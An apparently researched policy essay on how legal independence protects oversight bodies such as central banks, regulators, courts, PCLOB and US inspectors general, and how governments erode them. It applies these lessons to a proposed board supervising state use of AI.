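Binder's comparison shows that legal independence doesn't stop politicians from pressuring central banks. But some pressure is a sign that the law has taken away a simpler option, since a leader who can give a bank orders has no need to pressure it. The evidence on whether independence helps a bank refuse is also mixed. Inflation tended to rise after an episode of pressure even when the bank reportedly resisted. Binder suggests that people raise their prices because they start to expect the bank to give in eventually.

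Gavin and Manger (2023) argue in *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* that a populist government willing to fight the central bank in public can often win concessions without changing the bank's legal status. They found that public pressure from populist governments was associated with lower interest rates and higher inflation, while pressure from other governments was not. A statute that constrains most leaders may therefore fail to constrain the ones for whom it was most needed.

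The most detailed evidence on a single institution concerns the Federal Reserve. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) used the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016 to identify more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Nixon and the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, spoke 34 times in the second half of 1971, with an election a year away. Burns, a Republican and a friend of Nixon's, reportedly gave in and cut interest rates.

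A president may also call the Fed for advice in a recession, so the number of contacts alone doesn't measure pressure. Drechsel used a statistical model that tracks several economic series together and isolates unexpected changes in each. He defined a burst of political pressure as a rise in contacts combined with lower interest rates and higher prices, and required that such a burst be the main reason for the spike in contacts in late 1971. He then used the model to find similar bursts in other years.

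Pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raised prices by about 7% over the following decade. It had no clear benefit for output and left unemployment unchanged. Drechsel defines such pressure as raising prices at first, so only the size and persistence of the rise are findings. The method also depends heavily on the Nixon episode, though the results were similar when Drechsel added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

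Burns had formal protections against dismissal throughout. They protected him from being fired for refusing, but they could not make him refuse.

### Regulators

In one respect, a body overseeing state AI would be more like a regulator than a central bank, because regulators decide about particular companies and cases and have no single numerical target. Findings about central banks don't automatically apply to regulators. Gilardi (2007) compared the formal independence of the two in Western Europe and found a pattern that cast doubt on the usual explanations of why governments delegate.

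The most encouraging result comes from *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2013), which found that regulators with stronger legal protections tended to be more independent in practice.

*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined about 700 top appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries. The more formal independence an agency had, the more likely its top jobs were to go to people with ties to a governing party. This makes sense for ministers, who don't need an ally in charge of an agency they can give orders to. If the law forbids orders, the appointment may be their only chance to influence what the agency does.

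Both findings can be true. An agency run by the government's allies will seldom clash with the government, and its head will seldom lose the job, so on many measures the agency will look independent until a different party wins. The law then protects those allies from the new government, so they may really constrain it, though they are hardly neutral.

Many American commissions have five members, of whom no more than three may belong to one party, and their terms expire in different years. In *Not-So Independent Agencies*, Devins and Lewis (2008) argued that party polarization has weakened this design. Presidents increasingly choose loyal partisans, and a commission aligns with the president once the president's appointees have a majority. Until then, members from the other party have more reason than before to resist.

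The protection therefore works mostly as a delay. Suppose a president takes office when three of the five members of the board controlling state AI are from the other party, and one member's term expires each year. The president will have a majority within three years, or within one if an opponent's term expires first. This delay could prevent a sudden abuse just after an election. It would do much less in the last year of the president's term, when the next election is close and an incumbent may be most tempted to abuse the systems. This assumes that the president cannot dismiss the opponents.

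### Courts and election commissions

Courts and election commissions resemble an AI board in a more important way, because their decisions can determine whether a leader stays in office. A constitutional court ruling can remove a president, as it did Yoon, while losing a dispute over interest rates leaves an incumbent to defend a slower economy.

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether legal protections make judges more independent in practice. Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, argued that those researchers were wrong to test each protection separately. In their data, only the rules on selecting and removing judges improved actual independence, and those worked in combination. A president can get around either rule alone. One who can't remove judges but picks every new one can change the court as judges retire, while judges picked by a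 neutral commission still have reason to avoid angering a president who can dismiss them.

That is a better result for rules about people than Cukierman and colleagues found for central bank governors. One possible reason is that a judge's power consists almost entirely of decisions, so who makes them is almost all that matters. A central bank's effect on prices also depends on whether the government can draw on its money. A body that only approves or refuses AI searches would be more like a court, while one that held the access keys or the chips would be more like a central bank.

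Gutmann and Voigt (2020), in *Judicial independence in the EU*, found that member countries with stronger legal protections for judges tended to have less independent courts in practice. The protections probably didn't cause this. The more likely explanation is confounding strong enough to reverse the sign of the relationship. Countries with long-trusted courts may never have felt a need to write down many protections, while newer democracies wrote strong ones because they distrusted their politicians. Gutmann and Voigt point to cultural differences, such as how much people trust strangers.

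Election commissions raise the same difficulty. Denmark's elections are clean even though a government ministry helps run them. Countries where the parties don't trust the ministry are more likely to create an independent commission, and they have more disputed elections to begin with. Simple comparisons can therefore make independent commissions look useless or even harmful. So Van Ham and Lindberg (2015), in *When Guardians Matter Most*, asked under what conditions a commission's design affects election integrity, instead of looking for one effect that holds everywhere.

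### What a statute can do alone

These studies give little support to the idea that a protective statute alone constrains politicians. The legal score had no predictive value in developing countries, and Turkey's bank, despite having one of the strongest laws in the world, came under pressure in more than half of the quarters Binder studied. The law seems to matter mainly where someone outside the protected body can block its repeal or punish a violation. That outsider might be a coalition partner, an opposition chamber, a court, or investors who will sell the government's bonds.

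The law matters as well as those defenders. Reform was associated with lower inflation in countries with moderate checks, and Hanretty and Koop found that regulators' statutes make a difference. A law gives the defenders a specific rule to defend. An opposition party can object when a president dismisses a governor in the third year of a six-year term, but it has much less to object to if the governor had no fixed term.

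The content of the law also matters. Some of the best results come from rules, such as limits on lending, that take a power away from the incumbent, or from rules that protect both the selection and removal of officials. The evidence is weakest for giving whoever is in charge a fixed term, which is often the first thing reformers ask for.

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, and no government has assigned independence at random. Legal independence is also less settled than it once looked. Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, found that legal independence was still rising worldwide up to 2023, but Garriga counted many reforms in the past two decades that reduced it.

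### How far the comparison with central banks holds for AI

People who want an independent body for state AI often cite central banks, the most successful example of politicians giving up a power they want. But that success depends on some unusual features of money.

Statistics offices publish inflation figures every month. If a central bank has a 2% target and prices rise by 9%, everyone can see that something went wrong, even if they disagree about whose fault it was. Acemoglu and colleagues chose to study central banks partly because other reforms have no target this clear. There is no equivalent figure for misuse of state AI. If a police agency runs 40,000 searches in a month, you can't tell from the total how many were proper. A board could fail for years without any published statistic changing, and a researcher who wanted to test whether such boards work would have no outcome measure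 to use.

The public also experiences inflation directly, while people whose records an AI system has searched usually never find out. Keefer and Stasavage argued in *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments* that central bank independence does not solve the problem of broken promises when citizens are poorly informed. They expected a fixed exchange rate to do more good in that case, because anyone can see whether the government has kept it. Few rules about state AI are so easy to check from outside. A ban on armed police robots might be, since people would notice one in the street, but they would not be able to see whether the police were breaking a ban on ranking protesters by their politics.

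Investors can punish a government for interfering with its central bank only if they find out about it. Drechsel found that political pressure moved inflation expectations much more than an ordinary cut in interest rates did. He thinks a main reason is that the pressure was visible, and that completely secret pressure would have no such extra effect. Pressure on a board that approves classified searches could well be completely secret, and so could its results.

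The reward for interfering is also larger. Nixon's pressure on the Fed brought inflation but, by Drechsel's estimate, no boom. An incumbent who controls a system that can search everyone's records may gain something more durable, such as damaging information about every likely rival.

The model in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* offers a rough way to think about this, although Acemoglu and colleagues didn't have AI in mind. With the invented numbers used earlier, distortion in the country with strong checks was zero with or without the reform. If AI doubles b, the gain from abusing power, from 10 to 20 and the other numbers stay the same, distortion rises to 6 without the reform but stays at zero with it. A country that never needed an insulated body might then need one, and the reform's past lack of effect in well-governed countries would be a poor guide to its future effect there.

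But AI might also weaken the checks, by removing the reluctant officials who used to enforce them. If α falls to zero while b doubles, distortion is 20 without the reform and 17 with it. The success of insulation would then depend on a country adopting it while its courts, legislature and voters can still enforce it.

The seesaw effect probably applies to state AI systems too. When Colombia's president lost access to cheap central bank credit, he spent from the budget instead. Similarly, an agency whose board blocks a search could buy the information from a data broker or request it from an allied country's intelligence service, even if the law barred the agency from switching to another model.

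More hopefully, the lending limits suggest that an AI law should restrict what the incumbent can physically get, such as the keys to the tax database, and not rely only on a board's courage. Political pressure can also be easier to observe in state AI than in monetary policy. Drechsel had to infer it from appointment diaries, whereas a well-designed AI system can record every request and refusal. Even if the cases stayed secret, a board could publish how often it refused and how often the government went ahead anyway, though a low number of refusals would still be ambiguous.

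Turnover would be easier to interpret, and outsiders can count it without access to classified material. If the head of an AI board has a seven-year term by law, but the last four heads each left within months of a new government taking office, the legal term offers about as little protection as the four-year term of an Argentine central bank governor.

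## How insulated bodies lose their independence

Argentine governments customarily replaced their central bank governors. Incumbents elsewhere have found ways around laws that restricted them. Most of these methods leave the body and much of its formal independence in place, so outsiders may take years to agree that it has become less independent.

### Turkey: replacing the leadership

On 6 July 2019, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed the governor of Turkey's central bank, Murat Çetinkaya, before his term was up, even though the bank had strong formal protections. The bank's main interest rate was 24%. Erdoğan, who believes high interest rates cause inflation, told members of his party that he had asked for cuts and not got them. Decrees issued when Turkey moved to a presidential system in 2018 had given him the power to appoint the governor alone. Lawyers disputed whether he could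 also dismiss one early, but no court reversed the dismissal.

The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut the rate to 8.25% within a year. The lira lost about 30% of its value in the first ten months of 2020, and in November Erdoğan dismissed him too. Naci Ağbal, a former finance minister from Erdoğan's own party, then raised the rate to 19%. Erdoğan dismissed him on 20 March 2021, two days after the last increase. The lira fell by as much as 15% when markets opened the following Monday.

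The next governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, had argued for lower rates in a newspaper column. In October 2021 Erdoğan dismissed three members of the bank's monetary policy committee, and a week later the committee cut rates by two percentage points. Inflation passed 85% a year later. Policy improved only because Erdoğan decided to change it after winning re-election in 2023. A new governor, Hafize Gaye Erkan, then raised the rate from 8.5% to 45% in about eight months.

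Ağbal's case suggests that appointing an ally isn't always enough, because the ally may come to see things differently. A president can deal with this through repeated dismissals, which show each successor the risk of disagreeing. But dismissals are public, and in Turkey investors sold the lira within hours of them. A president who dismissed the head of an AI board would not face that market reaction.

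### Poland: packing and rerouting appointments

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal has 15 judges, whom the lower house of parliament elects for nine-year terms. In October 2015, shortly before it lost an election, the governing majority filled five seats. Two of them would become vacant only after the new parliament had met, so the outgoing majority was itself taking seats that the new parliament should have filled.

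President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the incoming Law and Justice party, refused to swear in any of the five. In December the new parliament elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore in four of them overnight, hours before the Tribunal was due to rule. The Tribunal held that the old parliament had validly filled three of the seats. Until his term ended in December 2016, the Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, kept the three rival judges from hearing cases, and the government refused to publish rulings it disliked. Duda then appointed Julia Przyłębska, one of the judges the new majority had elected, and she let the three sit, completing the capture of the court after about 14 months.

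Law and Justice needed a different method for the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges to the president. Judges had chosen 15 of the council's 25 members. The constitution required those members to be judges but did not clearly state who should pick them, and a law passed in December 2017 gave the choice to parliament. This let the party change who replaced ordinary judges, so it did not have to dismiss them one by one. By 2023 the new council had helped to appoint more than 2,000 judges.

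### Hungary: removing powers and money

Hungary set up a Fiscal Council in late 2008, during a financial crisis, to check the government's budget forecasts. Its three members had single nine-year terms, and it employed about 30 people. George Kopits, a former International Monetary Fund economist, chaired it.

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010. That autumn, the country's Fiscal Council criticized the government's budget plans as opaque and too optimistic. Parliament responded by removing the council's funding and staff and ending its members' nine-year terms after less than two years. From 2011, a new council with the same name consisted of the central bank governor, the head of the State Audit Office and a chair appointed by the country's president. A former Fidesz legislator already headed the audit office, and the new chair had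 been finance minister in an earlier Fidesz government.

The new constitution, in force from 2012, then gave this council a veto over the budget, which its predecessor had lacked. But a council without economists of its own can hardly test the government's figures, and members who owe their posts to one party can use a veto against the next government. The change might still look like progress on an index of legal powers. Parliament also barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing most budget and tax laws.

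A separate source of funding protects an agency less than it seems to if the legislature can change it. Congress funded the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from the Federal Reserve's income to keep it out of yearly budget fights, but in 2025 it cut the maximum the bureau can receive by nearly half. The administration also wants to lay off about half of the bureau's remaining staff. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit declined to approve the layoffs immediately and sent the plan to a district judge, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

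### Mexico: abolition

Mexico's transparency institute, INAI, could order federal agencies to release documents, and the agencies had almost no right of appeal. It also enforced the rules on personal data. The constitution guaranteed its autonomy, and the Senate chose its seven commissioners.

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador called INAI, Mexico's transparency institute, expensive and useless. In March 2023 he vetoed two of the Senate's choices for commissioner. When another commissioner's term ended, INAI had four members and needed five to meet. Appeals piled up for almost five months until the Supreme Court let the four meet without a fifth.

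In Mexico's June 2024 elections, López Obrador's party and its allies won enough seats to change the constitution, or came close enough to find the missing votes. That December, under his successor Claudia Sheinbaum, an amendment abolished INAI, which oversaw access to government documents, and six other bodies, including the regulators of competition, telecommunications and energy. The government argued that ministries could do the work for less money. INAI closed in March 2025, and its work on access to documents passed to the anti-corruption ministry. If one of the president's ministries refuses to release a document, the citizen who requested it now has to appeal to another of the president's ministries. A new body with some separate status replaced the competition regulator, partly because Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada includes obligations on competition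 policy.

### How long do insulated agencies survive?

American agencies are closed more often than people tend to think. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of the 175 agencies he traced from 1923 still existed in 1973, but his method missed every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), followed agencies created from 1946 onward and found that 62% had been closed by 1997. Changes in political control were one of the main causes.

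Lewis later found that agencies with insulating features, such as a place outside the cabinet departments or a board with fixed terms, last longer than agencies without them. Insulation may not be the only reason, since Congress probably gives the strongest protection to agencies that already have powerful supporters.

Survival is also a lenient test. Turkey's central bank and Poland's Constitutional Tribunal would both count as successes by Lewis's measure, because both still exist. His findings are good evidence that insulated bodies are hard to abolish, which gives incumbents a reason to capture or paralyze them instead.

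### A board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) inspects secret US counterterrorism programs and advises the president and Congress. Its advice helped persuade Congress in 2015 to end a program in which the government held Americans' phone records itself, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). The board resembles the kind of inspector many people want for state AI.

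The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members to do business. In January 2025 four seats were filled, three of them by Democrats, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). On 21 January the White House emailed the Democrats asking them to resign within two days. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten did not comply and received dismissal notices, JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reported. After the third Democrat also left, only a Republican, Beth Williams, remained. President Trump could stop the board from doing business without going to Congress, by dismissing members and not nominating replacements.

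LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement. He wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. On 1 July, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), a D.C. Circuit panel suspended his order, noting that Congress had written no limit on removal into the board's statute. The two men argued that the board could not work without a quorum, but the panel gave more weight to the harm of forcing a president to work with officials he had removed.

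In October 2025 the court paused the appeal until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The outcome still appeared open on 13 November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the board. By then the board had lacked a quorum for more than 21 months.

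The board could still publish reports because, in October 2024, its full membership had adopted rules letting staff do so when it lacked a quorum. A lone member could speak only for herself and could not issue board reports, as LeBlanc had explained in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. In April 2026 the staff used the rules to publish PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and the collection sweeps in Americans' messages too. The report supported the surveillance powers, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said no one should fall for it.

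The staff may have been right about the program, but the report still carried the board's name, and readers could not know whether a bipartisan board would have reached the same conclusion. Meanwhile, the FBI had lost the internal audit office it set up in 2020 to improve compliance with the same law, according to a text in the Congressional Record.

### Seventeen inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside US agencies, where they investigate waste and abuse and report to both Congress and the agency's head. The president may dismiss them, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. Congress strengthened the requirement for reasons in 2022, after Trump removed several inspectors general in his first term.

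On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. Each received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Congress had received no notice or reasons.

Eight of the fired inspectors general sued on 12 February. They included the inspectors for the Defense Department and for Veterans Affairs, the department with the most high-impact AI uses in the federal inventory. Two days later, Judge Ana Reyes refused their emergency request and threatened sanctions if they did not withdraw it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS Inspector General*.

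On 24 September, Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she did not reinstate any of the inspectors. To be reinstated, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not compensate for later. If she sent them back, Trump could give Congress the required notice and reasons, then lawfully dismiss them again after 30 days. She wrote that "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). CBS News reported that she told the inspectors they deserved better from their government but that the court could not give them more.

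Her reasoning follows from how Congress wrote the protection. A notice rule delays a dismissal without forbidding it, so a president who skips the notice takes away only the delay. Eric Soskin, the dismissed inspector at the Transportation Department, thought the president was entitled even to skip the notice. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), he supported the government and argued that the Constitution makes removal at will the normal rule.

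Reyes also postponed the question of back pay until after *Slaughter*. The case was still open in July 2026, 18 months after the dismissals, when she set out steps for the two sides to seek a final judgment, with a conference due in late August.

Trump had begun to fill the posts long before then. By September 2025 the Senate had confirmed Cheryl Mason, a former adviser to the secretary of Veterans Affairs, as that department's inspector, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). Trump had also replaced the Education Department's acting inspector, who had told Congress that officials there were obstructing an investigation into staff cuts.

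The inspectors' offices kept operating after the dismissals, and the one at the health department had more than 1,600 employees. Their staff can still audit AI systems, but they now know that whoever signs the audit may be dismissed. In *AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that independent inspectors should enforce the rules on government AI, and they cite the dismissals as one way the administration had already swept safeguards aside.

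### Central review of decisions

An incumbent can take over a board's decisions without replacing any of its members. On 18 February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. Since 1981 presidents had required ordinary agencies to send important draft rules to the White House budget office for review, but had exempted independent commissions. The order ended that exemption, told the budget office to review how the commissions spend their money, and barred their staff from adopting legal interpretations that contradict the president's or the attorney general's. It exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates but covered its supervision of banks.

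The Democratic Party sued over how the order might affect the Federal Election Commission. A judge dismissed the case in June 2025 because the party had not shown that the administration was about to use the order against the commission.

Supporters see central review as the coordination that Kagan described, extended to agencies that had not been subject to it. But this review is much harder to observe than a dismissal. If the budget office objects to a draft and the commission drops it, the public may never learn that the draft existed.

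### Investigating members

In August 2025 Bill Pulte, a Trump appointee who heads the federal housing finance regulator, accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of misstating on mortgage applications which home was her main residence, and referred her to the Justice Department. Ten days later Trump announced that he had dismissed her for cause. Cook denied wrongdoing and stayed in office under court orders. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she could remain while her case continues in the lower courts, according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*. The ruling may do little to protect other officials. In October the administration argued that it does not let the head of the Copyright Office stay in her post during her own case, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

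The Justice Department also investigated the cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters. In January 2026 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that prosecutors had served subpoenas, and called the inquiry a pretext for pressure over interest rates. The Fed left rates unchanged later that month. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate committee that approves Fed nominees, said he would oppose all of them until the matter was resolved. The department later dropped the investigation, and Kevin Warsh succeeded Powell as chair on 22 May, according to The Regulatory Review's *A New Era at the Federal Reserve?*.

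Protected officials should still be subject to criminal law, and removing them for cause requires someone to investigate whether cause exists. But the incumbent can choose whom to investigate. Even a failed investigation costs its target money and causes months of worry, and it may discourage the next person asked to serve.

### What slowed or reversed it

Court orders protected independence best when they came quickly and the government had money at stake. In July 2018 a Polish law lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed more than a third of them. In October the European Union's top court ordered Poland to suspend the law. The judges went back to work, and parliament repealed the change before the end of the year. Poland depended on EU funds, and the court acted before replacements had settled in. The dismissed American inspectors general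 waited eight months for a ruling, and by then the Senate had begun to confirm their successors.

Undoing the rest has been much harder. A coalition under Donald Tusk took office in December 2023, and within months the European Commission released up to €137 billion that it had withheld. But Tusk's government lacked the votes to override a presidential veto. When parliament passed a bill to let judges choose the judicial council's members again, Duda sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal that his allies had filled. In 2024 the government stopped publishing that Tribunal's rulings, as Law and Justice had done in 2016. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had backed, succeeded Duda in August 2025, so the veto stayed with Tusk's opponents.

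The government also had to decide what to do about more than 2,000 judges and their many rulings. Removing all the judges might itself damage the courts, but leaving them in place would reward the capture. An AI board's successors would face a milder version of this problem, because someone would have to review years of approved searches and names on watchlists.

Ordinary civil-service law has also held up in at least one prominent case. In July 2025, the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor and the daughter of a former FBI director whom Trump dislikes, citing only the president's constitutional powers and "the laws of the United States". In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026) held the dismissal unlawful and awarded her back pay, according to Law360's *Maurene Comey Illegally Fired, Entitled To Pay, Judge Holds*. However, the ruling came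 15 months after she lost her job. The rules at issue protect millions of federal employees, and they could protect the technicians who would run an AI board's systems even if they did not protect the board's members.

### The same techniques applied to AI

The quickest way to end a board's independence would be to revoke its credentials. The agencies revoked the inspectors general's credentials after the president had dismissed them, but with an AI system an agency could skip the dismissal. If a board's power consists of holding a key needed to approve each search, an administrator could end that power in minutes by canceling the key. The members would keep their titles and salaries, so no removal rule would apply. They would notice at once, but the public might not, especially if the work was classified and the agency called the cancellation a security measure.

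Packing could also become faster. A board facing thousands of requests a day would probably use an AI model to screen them and review only the doubtful ones itself. Whoever updates that model can change most of the board's decisions without appointing anybody. Law and Justice needed 14 months and a public fight to change the majority on a court, while a retrained screening model could be ready within days. Outsiders could detect the change by running old requests through the new version and comparing the answers, but only if someone outside the agency's control had kept the old requests and answers.

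An agency can shrink an AI board's powers by reclassifying uses, without the kind of law Hungary's parliament had to pass to weaken the Fiscal Council. If the board must approve "investigations", the agency can describe a search as "data quality testing", and officials who have learned which descriptions pass, as in Peterson's model, will know what to write. US agencies can already do something similar openly, since they decide for themselves whether a use counts as high-impact. Reclassification is probably the hardest of these techniques to detect, because each change looks like routine paperwork.

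Withholding computing power is a new way to weaken an oversight board, much like cutting its budget. Suppose 20 of the million queries a system handles in a day are illegal, and the board's auditors can recognize one when they read it. If they have enough computing power to check a random tenth of the log, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the agency that runs the data center cuts their computing power by nine-tenths, they can check only one query in a hundred, and the chance falls to 18%. The board's budget would show no change, and the agency could blame a shortage of chips. A board with its own hardware would be much safer from such cuts.

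Buying a rival system has the same effect as abolishing the board, because the board is left supervising a system that the agency no longer uses for sensitive searches. The purchase requires only a contract, whereas abolishing INAI required a constitutional amendment. Civilian contracts usually leave a public record, but classified ones often don't. A sudden fall in queries on the supervised system would be a useful warning that the agency has switched.

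A board would lose its quorum about as quickly as it does now, but the effect of losing it would depend on the system's default. If the system can't run without the board's approval, empty seats stop it, and the incumbent has a reason to fill them or to demand an emergency override. If the system runs unless the board objects, empty seats remove the check. PCLOB was in the second position.

AI would extend central review furthest, because the White House has only enough staff to read the most important draft rules. Software could check every draft and refusal by a board against the president's wishes before anyone outside saw it. A board that writes on government computers might not know this was happening.

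The tactic of investigating board members might change most, because the board would be overseeing the best tool for it. The case against Cook began with a few mortgage documents. A system with access to tax, travel and property records could search the pasts of every board member and their relatives in an afternoon and rank what it found. Nobody would know about the search until someone made an accusation. The activity log would record the search, which is a strong reason to keep a copy where the incumbent can't delete it.

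## What constitutional law allows

A US president no longer needs most of these techniques to change who sits on a federal board. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason, and its reasoning applies to most agencies that enforce federal law. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let a Federal Reserve governor stay in office while she fights her dismissal. Congress can still limit a president's use of AI in several ways, but setting up a commission whose members serve long terms and can be removed only for cause is probably no longer one of them.

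### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC enforces laws on competition and consumer protection. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its 1914 statute allowed the president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and cited none of the grounds in the statute.

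A trial judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement because the Supreme Court had already upheld the same statute in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who obstructed the New Deal. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for back pay. The justices unanimously ruled for the executor, reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its commissioners used none of the president's executive power and Congress could protect them from dismissal.

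In *Slaughter*, Chief Justice John Roberts and five other justices rejected that account of the FTC. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who can't carry out every law alone. Roberts wrote that the officials who help are using the president's power, so the president must be able to dismiss them and must answer to voters for what they do. He relied on the first Congress's debates in 1789 and on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates and judges companies, and sues them in court, all of which Roberts treated as executive work.

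The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* except the rule that an agency using "no part of the executive power" may be independent of the president. Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on the ruling for 90 years to build agencies insulated from presidents, and Roberts replied that this was the problem.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and that Congress and presidents of both parties had been creating commissions whose members were protected from removal since 1887. She wrote that accountability to the president matters, but so do stability and impartial administration, and that elected politicians should weigh them against each other. She also argued that the other protections depend on the removal rule. A limit on how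 many members may come from one party achieves little if the president can dismiss everyone from the other party. The FTC was down to two commissioners when the Court ruled.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress gave these agencies broad powers to make rules and decide cases on the assumption that presidents would not control the agencies, but presidents now will. Congress can grant such powers by a simple majority, but if a president vetoes a law taking them back, it needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

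### What the ruling leaves open

The Court declined to say where executive power ends. It suggested that Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, for example by investigating and reporting. Its ruling did not cover the Federal Reserve or specialized courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges.

Congress's power to protect lower-ranking officials from being fired is also unsettled. An 1886 decision lets Congress protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head, and the civil service rests on similar protections. *Slaughter* did not overturn these protections, but Sotomayor noted that the majority's argument applies even to the lowest officers. In August, CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported that a federal appeals court would consider the dismissal of two immigration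 judges in the fall, a case that could affect federal workers much more widely.

This matters for state AI because a technician or career lawyer may hold an access key. Congress could require two career officials to approve each search of the whole population's records, and civil service law would protect them from dismissal for refusing an illegal order. But a politically appointed superior could reassign the key. The government can also reclassify the job. Gorsuch mentioned a 2026 rule that moved tens of thousands of additional positions into a category without the usual protection.

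### Trump v. Cook

Lisa Cook's term on the Federal Reserve Board runs until 2038, and by statute the president can remove her only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss her over allegations about her mortgages, the first time in the Fed's 111-year history that a president had tried to fire a governor. The case reached the Supreme Court on a request to suspend the court order keeping her in office, so the justices did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether they justified dismissal.

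The government argued that only the president could judge what counts as cause or, alternatively, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence would do. Cook wanted a much narrower definition that excluded private conduct before she took office. Roberts, writing for five justices, rejected all these positions. Courts can review the president's reason, which must meet a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. A judge should ask whether the reason shows that the official is unfit or the president just wants someone more agreeable.

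Cook won on procedure. Since 1901 the Court had said that an official with a fixed, protected term must get notice and a hearing before removal. Roberts held that this required at least some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. It did not require a trial or a meeting with the president, and an exchange of documents could be enough. The government claimed that Cook had received notice through Trump's social media post, which read "Cook must resign, now!!!" and linked to a news article, but Roberts rejected that claim.

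The Court also held that judges may order that a governor stay in office while a case continues. If judges could not do this, a president could dismiss someone for an absurd reason, fill the seat and pay compensation years later. The dismissed inspectors general never got such an order.

Formal protection of this kind still allows the president to make a second attempt at removal. Roberts noted that Trump could try again if he followed the proper steps, and Trump did try again. CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* reported that the White House had told Cook that Trump was considering firing her, and ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026) reported on 7 August that it had demanded a response from her. By the end of that month, Cook was arguing that the allegations gave no legal ground for removal, according to Black Information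 Network's *Trump Tries Again To Remove Lisa Cook After Supreme Court Blocked Firing* (2026). If a court has to rule on the new attempt, it may have to decide what counts as "cause".

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The government had not challenged the Fed's removal protection, but Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that it was unconstitutional under *Slaughter*. Roberts answered by citing the history of the first two national banks. The first Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791. The federal government owned part of it, but its directors answered only to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted it that way because he thought even a suspicion of political control would damage the bank's credit. The Second Bank followed in 1816, and the president appointed and could remove only five of its 25 directors.

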